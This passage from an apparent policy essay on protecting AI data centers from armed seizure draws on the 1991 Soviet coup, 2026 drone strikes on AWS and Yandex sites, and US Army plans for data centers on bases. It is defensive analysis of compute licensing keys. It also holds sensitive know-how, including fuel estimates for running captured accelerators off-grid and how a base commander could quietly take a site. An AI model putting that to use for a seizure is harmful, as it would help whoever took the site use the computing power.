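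On August 18, plotters confined Gorbachev to his holiday villa in Crimea and cut its communications. The briefcase's link failed too, according to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009). The officers responsible for the briefcase took it back to Moscow the next day. Gorbachev was still the lawful president but could no longer give or refuse permission through the network. One of the plotters, the defense minister Dmitry Yazov, had his own briefcase.

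Sources disagree on whether the plotters could have launched nuclear weapons without Gorbachev. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, argued that the General Staff had the necessary codes and could send a launch order without the president. Other accounts suggest that disconnecting Gorbachev's briefcase disabled part of the system. According to some later reports, the commanders of the rocket forces, air force and navy privately agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters. No such order is known, so neither the technical safeguards nor the commanders' willingness to refuse was tested.

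The effect of cutting Gorbachev's line depends on which account is right. If a launch needed his permission, isolating him would have left the plotters unable to launch. If the General Staff could act without him, the plotters would have removed someone who might have objected, without losing the ability to launch. In an AI licensing scheme, the effect of a captor cutting off a keyholder would likewise depend on whether another key could replace the missing one.

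### Attacks on data centers in 2026

In September 2025, War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* described physical attacks on data centers as unprecedented. Six months later, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Some accounts describe a direct strike in Bahrain, but iPress' *Коли хмара стає мішенню*, a translated analysis, attributes the damage to a strike on a neighboring facility.

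The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for attacks on data centers and alleged that the sites supported enemy intelligence work. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, relaying Bloomberg, describes American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran linked to the Guards.

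According to Mint's *Decoded*, besides the damage from the explosions, the strikes on the Amazon sites disrupted the electricity supply and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water damaged more equipment. In September, AWS said it could not restore access to data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies they could still reach.

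In October, Ukrainian drones reportedly struck three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. The centers housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 accelerators, which would be hard for Russia to replace because of chip export restrictions. The attacks disrupted email, payments and navigation. The long-term effect on Russian AI development is uncertain.

In all these cases, the attackers wanted to damage or disable the sites, and they did it from a distance. They didn't need passwords, licenses or the cooperation of anyone inside. But a captor who wants the computing power has to keep the site working.

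### Destruction as a last resort for defenders

The same difference gives defenders an option that doesn't depend on keys. If soldiers seize a site that has no lock, or get past its lock, a government that still commands loyal forces could destroy the accelerators. The March strikes suggest it could do so without retaking the building. The Turkish plotters similarly bombed a Türksat station they had failed to control.

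Damaging the power or cooling system would be less drastic. Mint points out that this can disable a facility even if its servers are intact, and that repairs may be slow. The lawful owners would have a better chance of recovering the chips. But the captor could also repair the site or truck the chips to another building, much as the looters in Melitopol took farm machinery to Chechnya.

Cutting off the electricity outside the fence would preserve even more. A rough calculation shows how much fuel a captor would need to replace it. Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, and the site's generators burn a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour:

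100,000 accelerators × 1.4 kW × 24 hours × 0.25 liters = 840,000 liters a day

That is 28 road tankers a day, each carrying 30,000 liters. An isolated militia would probably run out of fuel quickly. Running only 10,000 accelerators would take about three tankers a day, which a captor with access to a fuel depot might manage for months.

Destroying a data center has serious drawbacks that refusing a license doesn't. Bombs could kill any staff the captor is holding in the building. Customers could permanently lose data, as some did at the Amazon sites. Keyholders can later grant a license they refused if the elected government retakes the site, but nobody can restore a burned accelerator. Destruction also doesn't affect model weights that the captor has already copied elsewhere.

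Destroying a captured site also requires someone who has the weapons and is willing to give the order. In the first days of a coup, loyal commanders might still control enough aircraft or artillery. After a successful coup, those forces answer to the captor. A foreign government could attack the site, but that would mean going to war. Destruction is therefore most useful when a government has lost the building but still controls its army, which is also when it has the best chance of retaking the building by force.

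A public threat to destroy the site might make it less attractive to seize, but plotters would have to believe that the government would sacrifice equipment worth billions of dollars and perhaps the lives of its own citizens. Tamper-responsive enclosures would make the threat more credible, because they act without an order and need not harm anyone. But they wouldn't respond if the plotters ran the chips under a valid license without tampering with them.

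### Data centers on Army bases

In late March 2026, while data centers in other countries were coming under attack, the US Army conditionally selected private companies to build and run commercial data centers on its land at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the developers would get land the Army considered underused, and the Army would get access to computing power. Mother Jones identifies the developers as the Carlyle Group and CyrusOne.

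In November, the Army invited proposals for nine more sites. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, lists them:

- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
- Sierra Army Depot, California

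Companies have until January 18, 2027, to propose a power plant, with or without a data center. The Army prefers projects with both and won't consider a data center alone. The leases would initially last 25 years. The plans could still change, and UA.News' *Армія США шукає проєкти електростанцій і дата-центрів для дев’яти баз*, relaying a report in The Hill, notes that the call doesn't commit the Army to build at every base.

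Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called AI "a strategic asset" in March and said the data centers would make the force more resilient. The November call puts more emphasis on electricity. *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Army wants private investors to pay for power plants that can supply its bases in an emergency. The Army doesn't promise to buy any of the electricity or computing capacity, so developers would have to find other customers.

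Developers would get large sites and long leases while many communities are resisting data centers. Nieberg cites a tally of nearly $64 billion in projects that developers delayed or canceled after local opposition. Mother Jones suggests that federal land may help developers avoid that resistance, though in its earlier call the Army still asked companies to plan for local objections.

Protection from attack is less prominent among the published reasons, but it is a plausible benefit. The Army's first preference for the data centers is a hardened, physically isolated campus approved for top secret work. The standard it cites is mainly meant to protect classified information. Fences, guards and thick walls would also hinder an armed gang, though they would do less against drones. The News International says data centers generally have strong ground security but can't defend themselves against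 a state's air strikes.

The risk is different if the attackers belong to the army that guards the base. The plotters at Türksat needed helicopters to reach the station, and before they arrived, its managers had tripled the number of guards and blocked the road with a fire engine. On an Army base, soldiers already control the gates and roads. A faction that included the base commander could take the data center without an assault, by changing the list of people allowed through the gate and posting its own guards at the door.

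Such a seizure might also be hard to notice. The commander could describe the extra guards as a precaution against terrorism, and distant keyholders would see no fighting on the news. If their servers signed licenses automatically, the site would keep receiving them. Keyholders would need a channel to the company's staff that bypassed the base's communications, and would have to treat unexplained silence as a reason to stop signing.

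Several features that make these sites useful to the Army could also help a captor:

| Feature | Benefit to the Army | Possible benefit to a captor |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant on the base | Electricity for at least 14 days without the grid, and preferably 90 | A utility outside can't stop the machines |
| Physically isolated campus | Protection for classified work | Distant keyholders can't easily send short licenses |
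| Domestic ownership and a review of foreign influence | Less risk of spying or sabotage | A foreign government is less likely to hold a key |
| Army control over the lease | Power to remove an unsuitable tenant | Whoever commands the Army may be able to remove the company |

The benefits to a captor are inferred from the terms of the call. The 14-day requirement is for emergency power to the base, but a captor who controlled the base could send that power to the data center instead.

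The ownership rules may matter most for compute keys. A foreign government is the keyholder best able to resist a domestic captor, but the Army is unlikely to let a foreign government block a site that handles top secret work. The Army might accept keyholders elsewhere in the United States, such as a court or a civilian agency. They could stop a rebellious base commander, though not a faction that had taken over the whole government.

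The lease could also give a captor legal cover, since a general who wanted the company out might begin by having an Army lawyer send a letter revoking it. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) explains that military departments can by default revoke such leases at will, although the Secretary can waive that right. Holland & Knight adds that the Army will generally reject financing that restricts its power to terminate a lease.

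### The limits of selected cases

These cases are well known because they were dramatic or consequential, so they can't show how often staff refuse or how often refusal works. The sources are also uneven. Türksat's employees could speak freely because the coup failed and the surviving government wanted to honor them. Engineers in occupied Ukraine or Myanmar take a risk if they describe their own resistance, and sabotage that succeeded quietly may never become known.

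The captors' aims also differed from those of people who might seize an AI data center. At Türksat and in the first hours in Myanmar, they wanted to shut something down. At Zaporizhzhia, the captor took over equipment that could cause a disaster if its operators left. None of these sites had hardware that needed regular signatures from distant keyholders, so the cases are better evidence about how people act under pressure than about how well such a lock would work.

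None of these cases was an armed seizure of an AI data center for its computing power. The accounts of the 2026 attacks describe strikes from a distance and mention no occupation. But those accounts aren't a systematic record, and a captor who took over a site quietly would have good reason to keep it out of the news.
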